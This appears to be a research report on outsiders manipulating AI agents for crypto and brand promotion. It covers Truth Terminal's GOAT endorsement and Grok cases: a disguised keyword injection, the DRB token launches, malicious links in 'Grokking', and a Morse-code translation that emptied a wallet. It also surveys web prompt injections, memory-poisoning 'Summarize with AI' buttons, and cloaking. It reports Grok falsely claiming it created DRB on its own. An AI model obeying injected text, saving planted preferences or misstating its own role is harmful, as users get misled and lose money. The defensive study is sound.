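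Ayrey also had money at stake. He disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000 and roughly 0.125% of the supply of about one billion tokens. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, other people had given him the tokens, he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and he had made no trades since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. The bot's wallet held about another 0.2% in mid-October. Both shares were small, but someone who approves an agent's posts and owns the token it promotes has a conflict of interest even if he never sells.

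### Who moved the market?

Strangers created GOAT and gave it to the bot's wallet. The bot supplied the name and theme and promoted the token, but its endorsement answered a question from its own operator. All of this could have happened without the bot having a plan to make money. Some retellings nonetheless credit the AI. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) says that the agent received a wallet containing GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million through promotion.

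Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* presents Ayrey as the main actor, with Andreessen funding a human being and both men playing along with a story about a robot. Ayrey could modify the code or shut the bot down, and he asked the question that produced the endorsement. Yet he denied any part in creating GOAT, and the token appeared only about an hour after the post that inspired it. He also complained about the coin talk and later built a filter against it, which would be odd if he were trying to promote as many tokens as possible.

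The third candidate is the crowd of traders. They can't have started the obsession, because the bot was posting about goatse three months before GOAT existed, but they do account for the launch, the constant tagging, the gifts and the RUSSELL spam. Their part is also the only one that other outsiders can copy. Outsiders can't choose an agent's training data or approve its posts, but they can study what it keeps writing about, build a token around that and flood its mentions.

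The belief that an AI was in charge also affected the price. About a week after the endorsement, spelling mistakes in the bot's posts made traders suspect that a human was writing them. GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day, according to BeInCrypto, and recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that language models also make typing errors. Some buyers evidently wanted the token because they believed an AI, rather than Ayrey, had chosen it.

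### What one price history can show

The reported market capitalisations differ mainly because the outlets looked at different moments.

| When | Reported market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 10 October | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| Before the bot's posts of 11 October | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 14 October | over $150 million | Protos |
| 15 October | over $225 million | Protos |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
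| Later peak | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |

The Block's reported price of $0.066 on 25 October is probably a mistake. It implies a market capitalisation of about $66 million, while other reports from that month gave figures several times higher.

The starting point matters more. CoinDesk's headline gain of 16,000% is measured from $1.8 million. Measured from the launch, the rise to $300 million is about 7.5 million per cent. By the same figures, GOAT had already multiplied 450-fold before the formal endorsement. Small purchases can produce such early gains because Pump.fun's pricing formula automatically raises the price as total demand grows, as *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains.

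Early buyers may also have expected the endorsement. If so, the price already reflected part of its effect before the post, and comparing prices before and after the post would understate that effect.

Later buyers had reasons to act besides the bot's endorsement. On 15 October an X account known for alarming stories about AI posted that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent, which had now "spawned" a token worth $150 million. DL News reports that GOAT doubled by the end of the day. The bot's endorsement made the story possible, but a human's post naming a famous investor probably caused much of that day's rise. On 24 October the exchange Binance began offering futures on GOAT, which let people bet on its price with borrowed money. The next day GOAT was down 17% and Fartcoin more than 30%.

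Measuring the effect of an endorsement requires a comparison with similar tokens that the bot ignored. Many should exist, since Pirate Wires writes that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour. But the press follows the few that rose sharply in price. Even if the endorsement had no effect, one token among thousands might have risen by luck and become famous.

RUSSELL is better evidence of a price effect because its price rose within minutes of the post, leaving less time for other causes. But it is a single trade in a small token, and buyers who knew about the spam may have raised the price themselves. GOAT shows that an agent can promote a stranger's token within hours and that people will buy it. It remains unknown how much of the $300 million the agent's posts caused.

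### The wallet after the boom

Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's interactions about cryptocurrency. The wallet was harder to deal with, since an AI cannot legally own one. In October 2024 he said he would keep the bot's holdings unchanged until there was a transparent way to govern them, and then transfer them to a trust or similar body.

On 21 January 2025, Ayrey sold some of the bot's Fartcoin and used the proceeds to buy more GOAT, according to CoinGape. CoinGape also reported that a large holder swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, which implies a price of 39 cents per GOAT, less than a third of its peak. CryptoRank put the bot's share of the GOAT supply at about 0.5% and described a council to safeguard the project. It also reported that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving Ayrey with a very large tax bill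 on unrealized gains.

Accounts differ on whether the legal body is in place. Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey set up a foundation in January 2025 through which the AI can enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* reports that the project's own wiki still listed the "legal container" as in progress in 2026. The foundation may exist but not yet have received all the assets. Moving the wallet to custodians would reduce Ayrey's control over it, but the body holding the GOAT would still benefit whenever the bot praised the token.

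### Other agents that comment on tokens

Well-documented cases of outsiders manipulating similar agents are hard to find. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) describes Zerebro, an agent that borrows themes from the Infinite Backrooms, and cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that AI-generated stories can have economic effects. Zerebro's developers set out to make content that spreads, so any promotion they intended would come from the operator rather than an outsider. The Block also mentions Luna, a chatbot that endorsed a token of the same name, which looks more like advertising than manipulation by an outsider.

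AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency trends, is a more plausible target. AIXBT's *FAQ* says it generates its posts from live data without human interference or sponsorship, and that its scores reflect the momentum of emerging stories about tokens. A ban on sponsorship stops people from paying the operator for a mention, but it doesn't stop traders from posting in large numbers to make a token look popular in the data the agent reads. It is not established whether anyone has influenced AIXBT's posts this way.

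## Case reports: what users got Grok to say on X

Grok, xAI's assistant on X, is easier to reach than Truth Terminal because anyone can tag it under a post and get a public answer. An outsider doesn't have to study its obsessions or flood its mentions. During 2025, users got Grok to praise a brand, to name tokens that traders then bought, and to repeat links that X didn't allow in adverts. In May 2026, someone used a similar request to steal tokens. Most of the money figures below come from the cryptocurrency trade press, and the account of the links comes from one security vendor.

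Readers have little to check Grok's answers against. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that Grok typically replied within a minute. Community Notes, X's system for volunteer-written corrections, displayed a note on only 3.3% of the same posts, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. In most cases, then, a reader couldn't tell whether an answer relied on a news agency or on a post by someone selling a token.

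### A made-up word that triggered praise

In February 2025, shortly before Grok began answering in public threads, the X user Fabian Stelzer posted a made-up word and an instruction. According to Stelzer, anyone who then used the word in a question to Grok 3 got a haiku praising a product called Glif. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, reproduces one of the haikus and calls X one of the most hostile environments imaginable for this kind of attack.

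The attack worked because Grok searches X, where anyone can post. According to X's help page, Grok decides whether to search public posts and the web before it answers, though Willison's impression was that it searched posts every time. A made-up word appears in no one else's posts, so a search for it puts the attacker's post, and little else, into the prompt.

Stelzer had also disguised the instruction as a message from a user who had already agreed on the haiku as part of some research, and had written it in unusual characters that resemble decorative lettering. Willison at first took it for a language such as Thai. The model read it without difficulty, but a person scrolling past would probably have ignored it, and a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases might have missed it.

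The made-up word also limits what the demonstration proves, because nobody types such a word into Grok by accident. A seller trying to change Grok's answers about water filters would have to get a post ahead of thousands of others on the subject.

An important exception is a name that the outsider invents and other people then ask about, such as the name of a new token. In the token's first hours, its promoters may have written nearly all the posts that mention it, so a trader who asks Grok about it could get an answer built mostly on their claims. The promoters wouldn't need to hide an instruction. Doing this deliberately would take little effort, but it isn't known whether anyone has.

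The demonstration is good evidence that the flaw existed, because Stelzer published the word and anyone could try it. But it involved only one word and one brand, and there is no sign that anyone bought anything because of it.

xAI had already heard about the problem. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who had reported several such flaws to the company, which closed all of them as "Informational". The original research, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, includes demonstrations in which Grok obeyed text inside images and PDF files. Grok still followed instructions hidden in a web page in August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), although that attack was after personal data.

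### A token name that became a launch order

Bankr is a trading bot that takes orders in plain English. X users tag @bankrbot and ask it to buy, sell, send or launch a token. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it and treats that account's posts as orders for the wallet. It launches tokens through Clanker, a service on the Base blockchain that puts the whole supply into a trading pool and pays the token's creator a share of the trading fees.

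On 7 March 2025, just after Grok started answering in public, a user called domin asked it to suggest a token name for Bankr. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, with the ticker DRB, and explained that the names were "short, memorable, and reflect the bot's financial focus" (ForkLog, 2025). Bankr launched the token. Its reply came 76 seconds after Grok's, according to the timestamps encoded in the X post IDs that Peaster (2025) links to in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*.

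Sources differ on who gave the order to launch the token. The Chinese-language outlet BlockTempo (2025) reports that domin had told Bankr to launch it once Grok answered, and Peaster also writes that the user deployed it. But Bankr handled the launch as if it were Grok's. At the time, a launch required the account's wallet to hold 5 million Bankr tokens, worth about $1,600. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from the Bankr community sent it the tokens. Clanker's fees also went to Grok's wallet. Most likely the user gave the order, Grok supplied the name, and Bankr combined the two and registered Grok as the creator.

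Other users copied the trick, asking Grok to name a dog-themed coin or a mascot coin, for example, and Bankr launched 16 more tokens, for a total of 17 by The Block's count. Judging again by the post numbers, a little under ten hours after DRB's launch Bankr's founder announced that the bot would stop answering Grok, so all 17 probably date from the same day.

Suggesting a name on request is weak support for a token, and DRB's large price rises came later. BlockTempo reports that DRB's market capitalisation stayed between $1 million and $2.5 million until 9 March, when Grok posted that DRB was the first token it had proposed. The market capitalisation then climbed to $16.7 million, fell by more than 64%, and rose again when Grok posted once more that DRB was the only genuine one. The Block puts the peak above $30 million, and Peaster puts it at $38 million.

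These later posts were full endorsements. According to BlockTempo, Grok kept telling people that it had created DRB without human involvement. This was false, since a person had asked for the name and another company's bot had issued the token. But this claim made DRB worth more than the other 16, much as GOAT's buyers wanted a token that an AI had chosen. Grok posts in threads when somebody tags it, so the statements were presumably answers to questions, and DRB holders had the most reason to ask. Nobody seems to have collected the questions, which would show how hard the askers had to push.

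ForkLog reports that "a series of leading questions" got Grok to suggest the name GrokCoin for its own memecoin and to provide a contract address, the identifier a trader needs to buy a specific token. An address is more useful to a promoter than a name because it sends buyers to that token rather than to its imitators.

People promoted DRB too. Base, the blockchain it traded on, posted on 10 March that AI was "owning wallets, making markets, and generating revenue". OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes Grok as exploiting a loophole to issue the tokens and lists two articles with "Grok Breaks Free" in their headlines. The jumps after Grok's posts suggest that the posts mattered, but there was too much other publicity to tell how much.

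### Who earned money from DRB?

Grok's wallet earned the most visible money. The lowest estimates of its fees are $182,600, from BlockTempo, and $270,000 after three days, from Bankr's developer. The Block reported over half a million dollars on 13 March. mleejr, an admirer, wrote in *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that the total was approaching $1 million by the end of the month.

These totals are plausible. According to BlockTempo, each trade carried a 1% fee, of which the creator received 40%, or 0.4% of the amount traded. Peaster gives DRB's trading volume as $25 million in one day, which would have earned Grok's wallet $100,000. (The Block describes the creator's share as 0.25% of the fees, but that would have been only $625 for the day, so it probably means 0.25% of the amount traded.) However, part of the income was in DRB, so its dollar value existed only on paper. mleejr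 estimates that the wallet had accumulated 1.2% of the supply.

None of the fees went to domin. A user who asks Grok for a token name profits by holding the token when others buy it, but no published trace shows that domin or anyone else did this. The RUSSELL trade is better evidence on this point because Arkham tracked one buyer's purchases and sales.

One outsider definitely profited, getting Grok to hand over roughly 4 ETH of its fees, then worth less than $10,000, about six and a half hours after the launch, judging by the post numbers. Bankr's founder explained how in a post that BlockTempo reproduces. Clanker lets anyone trigger the payment of a creator's fees, but the money always goes to the creator's wallet. Somebody triggered the payment to Grok's wallet, and Grok was then "tricked into sending" the money on. Bankr stopped answering Grok because of this. The wallet kept collecting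 fees, and nobody at xAI was managing it.

### Asking where a video came from

In September 2025, Nati Tal of the security company Guardio Labs described a scheme he called "Grokking". X didn't allow links in promoted (paid) posts, so scammers promoted videos with sexual content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field under the player, which X apparently didn't scan. They then tagged Grok in a reply and asked where the video was from. Grok read the field and replied with the link in clickable form. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team that relays Guardio's findings, adds that the scammers asked the question from a different account than the one that posted the video.

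Experts quoted in the press discussed the scheme as a kind of injection, but it contained no instruction to the model. Grok received an ordinary question, answered it correctly as far as the "From:" field went, and did not recommend the link. But readers may well assume that a link is safe when the platform's own assistant posts it. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) attributes the extra credibility to Grok's status as a verified system account.

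The scammers earned money by sending visitors to other sites. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections*, the links led through dubious advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests (the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots), programs that steal information, and other suspicious content. Guardio told the outlet it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each making hundreds or thousands of similar posts until X suspended it.

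People who were paying for adverts did this many times, so they probably expected to make money, but that doesn't show how much, if anything, they made. Guardio gave no figures for clicks, infected computers or dollars, and the coverage relies on its observations without independently reproducing them.

The reach is also uncertain. Tal wrote of posts with "millions of impressions", but those impressions were of the promoted videos, not Grok's replies beneath them. Bobek and colleagues found that most of Grok's replies reach very few people. A reply under a heavily promoted video would surely reach more. If 500,000 people saw the video and one in a hundred opened the replies, 5,000 could have seen the link.

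How much the scammers gained from Grok's reputation is less clear. They could presumably have posted the link in a reply from an ordinary account, but X might have scanned it, and readers would have had less reason to trust it. Getting Grok to post the link avoided both problems. Tal also argued that Grok's repetition improved the links' standing with search engines, which is possible, but he didn't test it.

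### A translation that moved three billion tokens

By May 2026, Grok's wallet held at least 3 billion DRB tokens, or 3% of the supply, probably in large part from trading fees. On 4 May, somebody took the tokens by asking Grok to translate a message.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and other reports describe roughly the same steps:

1. Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr Club membership in the form of an NFT, a unique blockchain token that here worked like a membership card. It reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer tokens.
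2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok published the translation, which tagged Bankr's account and asked it to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker.
4. Bankr treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the membership was a gift from the attacker, while CryptoSlate writes only that the attacker found it in the wallet beforehand. If it was a gift, this was the second time someone had expanded what Grok's account could do by sending it something, after the gift of Bankr tokens that made the DRB launch possible. Truth Terminal's admirers sent it tokens in the hope of influencing its posts, but a gift to Grok's wallet could expand the account's abilities without influencing the model, because Bankr unlocked functions based on the wallet's contents and the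 wallet couldn't block incoming transfers.

Grok played a small part by translating a puzzle, which is normal work for an assistant. A filter checking the incoming message would have found only dots and dashes. The text became dangerous when Grok posted it under its own name, because Bankr was scanning Grok's posts for commands.

Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". In practice, this included anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence. Bankr correctly identified the order as coming from Grok's account, but it could not tell whether anyone responsible for the account wanted the payment. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's posts for this reason, but its developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software.

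Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. This range is reasonable, since FXEmpire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics* gives a market capitalisation of about $6.1 million two weeks later, and 3% of that is about $182,000. But MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) reports that the attacker sold quickly and that the price crashed before recovering. The sale therefore probably brought in less.

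The attacker returned most of the money. Bankr's founder said 80% had been returned and the rest was under discussion, but according to the MEXC article, the wallet received everything. A group of DRB holders disputed Bankr's friendly description of the return, saying the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had found out his personal details. If he kept 20% of the $174,000 that BeInCrypto reports, he made about $35,000, but an attacker who hid his identity better might have kept it all.

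The transfer is among the best documented events in this field, because anyone can look it up on the blockchain. The message that caused it is less certain, because the attacker deleted the original, CryptoSlate could not review it, and the wording in circulation comes partly from Grok's own answers to later questions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) therefore puts "reportedly" before nearly every step. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the event as an incident because property was stolen, while the OECD monitor had classed the 2025 launches only as a hazard.

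This theft didn't depend on persuading any reader, so it wasn't an endorsement. It matters here because software can also read and act on an agent's public posts. A human follower might wonder why Grok was suddenly giving tokens away, but Bankr checked only the account and the format of the post.

Agents that control their own wallets can lose money without a second bot. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for about $320, and it sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. Reports treated the transfer as an error. Grok's case is more unusual because another company had attached the wallet to Grok's account. Since August 2026, Grok has been able to prepare cryptocurrency transactions through the payments company MoonPay, but the user has to approve each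 one with a passkey, a credential stored on the user's own device (Grigera Naón, 2026, *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto*).

### What the outsiders borrowed

| Episode | What Grok had to do | Who could gain | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, February 2025 | Obey a disguised order in a post | The brand it praised | Anyone could repeat it at the time, but no sales are known |
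| DRB, March 2025 | Suggest a token name | Holders of the token | Public records of launches and fees, but no traced trader |
| Grokking, September 2025 | Name a video's source | Scammers selling traffic | One security vendor, with no figures for clicks or income |
| Wallet, May 2026 | Translate Morse code | The thief | Public record of the transfer, but the message is gone |

In every case the outsider could have posted the same words from an ordinary account, but they would have been much less effective. A haiku about Glif from a stranger is spam, and a payment order from a stranger's account can't empty Grok's wallet. The outsiders needed Grok to post the words, and none of them had to break into its account to make that happen.

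Only the keyword demonstration relied on an order that the model should have recognised as illegitimate. Suggesting a name, reading out a video's source and translating a message are all reasonable requests, and a model that was excellent at rejecting injected instructions could still comply with them. The harm came from facts outside the question, such as X's rule about links in adverts or the fact that Bankr read Grok's posts. But the replies were more suspicious than the requests. An unknown link under a sexual video, or a sentence ordering another bot to send 3 billion tokens, looks odd even to someone who hasn't seen the question.

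These episodes are known because they worked or because somebody published them, so they can't provide a success rate. The 17 tokens come closest to providing one, since Grok supplied a name for each. BlockTempo wrote that the market focused mainly on four. DRB and the mascot coin each passed $10 million in market capitalisation, while the other two were worth $755,000 and $512,000 on paper when the article appeared. The other 13 got the same kind of reply from the same account, but reports on the episode don't give their prices.

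## Field surveys: promotional instructions on the web, in assistants' memory and on an agent forum

In field surveys, researchers search large collections of emails, web pages or forum posts and count the attempts at manipulation, including the failed ones. The news reports about Truth Terminal and Grok start instead with an agent that somebody has already manipulated. Many of the attempts found in 2026 came from ordinary companies that want assistants to recommend them.

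### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some company blogs offer readers a "Summarize with AI" button. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to plant recommendations in readers' own assistants. The method has four steps:

1. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok. Most major assistants accept links with a prompt attached to the web address.
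2. A reader who clicks arrives in their own account with the prompt already filled in, and the assistant runs it.
3. The prompt requests a summary of the page, as the reader expects. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best in its field.
4. If the assistant has a memory feature and complies, it saves the request as if the reader had stated a preference. The harness can then add the saved note to the prompt weeks later, when the reader asks which supplier to choose.

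This is memory poisoning that the reader unknowingly helps carry out. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among Copilot's protections, but that protection probably does little here because the link puts the promoting company's text where the user's own words normally go. A careful reader could find the extra request by inspecting the link, but most people have no reason to check, since the button does produce a summary.

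Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, companies asked assistants to memorise whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Another prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known site.

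Microsoft traced the technique to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website, and to website plugins that do the same. Promoters advertise the tools as a "growth hack" for building a company's presence in AI memory. After installing a plugin, a company pays almost nothing for each further attempt.

The success rate is unknown because Microsoft counted attempts, not changed recommendations. It didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone later received different advice. The number of changed answers could be far smaller than the number of clicks. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 readers click a button, one assistant in five saves the note, and one in twenty of the affected readers later asks a question in the company's field. The note then reaches the prompt for only 100 answers, and it won't change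 all of them. Microsoft says that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

The count of 50 includes each prompt only once, whether it appeared in one email or a million, and omits buttons whose links nobody emailed. The search queries that Microsoft published for other companies' security teams look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite", and if the researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed prompts worded differently. The true number of companies is therefore probably well above 31.

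### Hidden orders on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted prompt injections on the open web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Then they reviewed the matches, because many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or news articles about injection.

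They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Another 3,312 cases came from two services that scan internet-connected servers directly. The researchers sorted the combined set by purpose, and the rows overlap because an injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
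| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for unclear reasons | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About a tenth of the injections are meant to manipulate reputations, the category that covers promotion, and less than a thousandth are meant for theft. Most of the rest are sabotage or self-defence by site owners who don't want AI systems to read their pages. The most common template was a demand for random numbers.

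The promotional injections include 1,040 pieces of praise for some content or product, 542 demands for citation, 502 demands for a positive review and 48 texts favouring a job applicant. The 139 hosts are a better measure of the number of promoters than the injection count, because one website repeated the same text, claiming to be the authoritative source on its subject, on 540 pages. That site accounts for nearly all the demands for citation.

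The categories also involve some judgement. On another host, 1,262 injections instructed assistants to send the user to a different domain. These sound like promotion, but the researchers must have put at least some of them outside the reputation category, which is too small to hold them all as well as the demands for citation.

Visitors could not see 87% of the injections, which sat in page metadata, in programmers' comments or in text of the same colour as the background. Of the Internet Archive's copies of affected pages from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. This figure probably overstates how long injections last, because it leaves out those that page owners had removed in the meantime. When the researchers checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone.

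Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models given the page as plain text, without the formatting that reveals hidden passages. These rates cover injections of every kind, and promotional ones may do better or worse. Their success is also harder to recognise, because a slightly warmer product description doesn't stand out in a summary the way a string of random numbers does.

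The researchers report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task, but they had mostly searched for wording that does this. This is the survey's main limitation, because the count would miss a merchant who politely asks assistants to prefer its products or who plants a fake review. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where agents such as Truth Terminal and Grok get much of their input.

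Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. The scan found pranks, attempts to deter AI readers, helpful guidance for summaries, and instructions to promote one business over others. One of the promotional texts appeared to come from automated search-optimisation software, which suggests that ready-made tools exist for this technique, as they do for the buttons.

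Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Its malicious category covers theft and destruction but not promotion, so the figure doesn't show whether promotional injections became more common. Google gave no totals. According to Khodayari and colleagues, the security company Palo Alto Networks gave none either in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, and neither company estimated how prevalent injections are. At one page in 124,000, injections are still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents.

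### Fake sites that want a payment or a recommendation

Finding just thirteen attempts at theft in a sample of this size does not show that criminals have no interest in the method, because a criminal needs only one page that ranks well for the right search. In July 2026, the security vendor Zscaler described two such operations in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

One site posed as the documentation for a Python library (a package of reusable code). Hidden text told AI coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The page also showed the offer to human programmers. Zscaler linked the site to ten repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that led to similar pages.

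It is doubtful whether any agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but according to SC Media, none of the payments was for the small amount the site requested. A Zscaler director told the outlet that the low price may be deliberate, since it would fall within a typical agent's spending limit.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address first when people searched for DeBank or asked whether it was safe. An assistant that complied would send users to the fake site.

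Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on 26 models. With no spending limit on the agent, four models paid for the fake licence. Only two accepted the fake DeBank site: GPT-5.4 when it was given other web pages but not the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was given only the fake one. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also present. The report shows that criminals are trying the method but not how common it is, because Zscaler sells protection against such attacks and chose which two sites to write about.

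### Instructions in plain sight

Many sites now publish a public file called llms.txt, in which the owner can describe the site to language models. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) surveyed popular websites and found the file on 1,144 of 6,648 domains. On about 70 sites, the owner had used it to tell models how to describe the site, to prefer its pages over other sources, or to recommend a particular product in response to general requests.

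That is about 1% of the domains, a far higher rate than the one host in 87,000 with a hidden order. One sample covers popular sites and the other much of the web, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because Khodayari and colleagues found fewer hidden orders on the most popular sites than on less popular ones. A survey that searches only for hostile phrases may therefore miss the most common type of promotional instruction.

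It is harder to say whether these requests are manipulation. Anyone can open the file, and some of what sites tell models is reasonable. Two documentation sites offered AI systems plain-text versions of their pages with an instruction to trust the page over training data, which is good advice if the software has changed. A request to recommend the owner's product whenever someone asks for something general is closer to the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the person asking is unlikely to read the file.

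The requests do have some effect in a laboratory. Chen, Chen and Karray took 66 of them and had a model write questions for which they would matter. Six models then answered each question with and without the request in the text. Including the request raised the share of answers that followed it by about seven percentage points, and by almost as much when the researchers marked the web content as untrusted. These conditions favoured the site owner, since every question suited the request and the model always received the file, which a real assistant might never open.

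The same study also tests for *cloaking*, in which a site sends one page to people and a different page to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own study, since an archive like Common Crawl would not reveal cloaking. Chen, Chen and Karray requested each page as an ordinary browser and under the names of various AI crawlers (programs that fetch pages for AI companies), then compared the results. Of the 4,705 distinct sites they reached, only four addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive, and three of those four were harmless documentation or introductions. But they would have missed any site that cloaks only for crawlers it can verify by their network address.

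### A magazine that sells adverts to AI agents

The fourth site belonged to a major news publisher, evidently *Time* magazine. It included a bank's sponsored text in the pages it sent to AI crawlers, but not in those it sent to people or Google's search crawler.

*Time* runs these ads as a commercial service with the advertising technology firm Mobian. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine converted its web pages into plain text that AI systems can read more easily, then began to sell space in them. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* describes the service's purpose as shaping what AI assistants say about brands. It also reports that the technology news site The Register reproduced Chen, Chen and Karray's finding, also using a program that imitated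 an AI crawler.

The arrangement blurs the distinction between advertisers and outsiders. As in ordinary advertising, the bank paid for the space and the code labels the text as sponsored. But the magazine sold the space, and neither OpenAI nor any other company whose assistant reads the page took part in the sale. To those companies, both the bank and the magazine are outsiders.

Little harm follows if the assistant tells a user that *Time* carries an advert for the bank. But if it repeats the claims without the advertising label, the bank's own copy appears to come from a respected magazine. Nobody has published a count of how often either happens.

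*Time* also wanted to sell advice on the same problem. According to Digiday, *Time*'s chief operating officer told a publishing conference that the company was comparing what a brand's adverts say with what AI answers say about it, and knew enough to turn this into a product. He called the way these systems produce answers a "black box".

### The hot-dog-eating journalist

Promoters can also influence chatbots without giving them instructions. In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, heard that people were changing chatbots' answers by publishing articles. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes his test of this, which took about 20 minutes. He wrote a post on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. The post claimed that the sport is popular in his profession and cited a contest in South Dakota, he explains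 in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT and Google then repeated his claim to people who asked.

This is planted evidence in its simplest form, and it worked on deployed products. His website didn't get much traffic, so the method doesn't require a famous publisher. But no other source covered hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Futurism explains that such tricks exploit an assistant's web searches for things its training data doesn't cover. Fabian Stelzer's made-up word had worked on Grok for a similar reason.

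Germain's result is therefore weak evidence about products that thousands of pages already describe. It is more relevant to a small local business or an obscure medical product, because one author might write most of what is available about it. It is also a single demonstration, and people who try this and fail have less reason to write about it.

Lily Ray, an executive at the search-optimisation agency Amsive, said that chatbots are easier to trick than Google was two or three years earlier. She knows the trade well, though her agency's clients have an interest in the subject. Search engines became harder to manipulate as their operators gained experience, and the same may happen with chatbots.

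### How much of Moltbook is crypto promotion?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that people are supposed to take part only through their agents. Agents there constantly read text by strangers, so an outsider can address thousands of them at once, and the agents can reply, vote and follow.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents from Moltbook's first nine days. They found at least one cryptocurrency keyword in 55.5% of the posts. They warn that this figure is inflated because one keyword, "MOLT", is both the name of a token and the first four letters of Moltbook. That keyword appeared in 44,094 posts.

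If those posts contained no other keyword, removing them would leave 23.5%. The remaining keywords may also match posts that aren't about tokens. The study counted the name of another token, CLAW, 28,639 times, but many agents on the forum run on software called OpenClaw. Other measures in the same study are much lower. The forum's cryptocurrency section had 1,453 posts, about 1% of the total, and only 35 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token.

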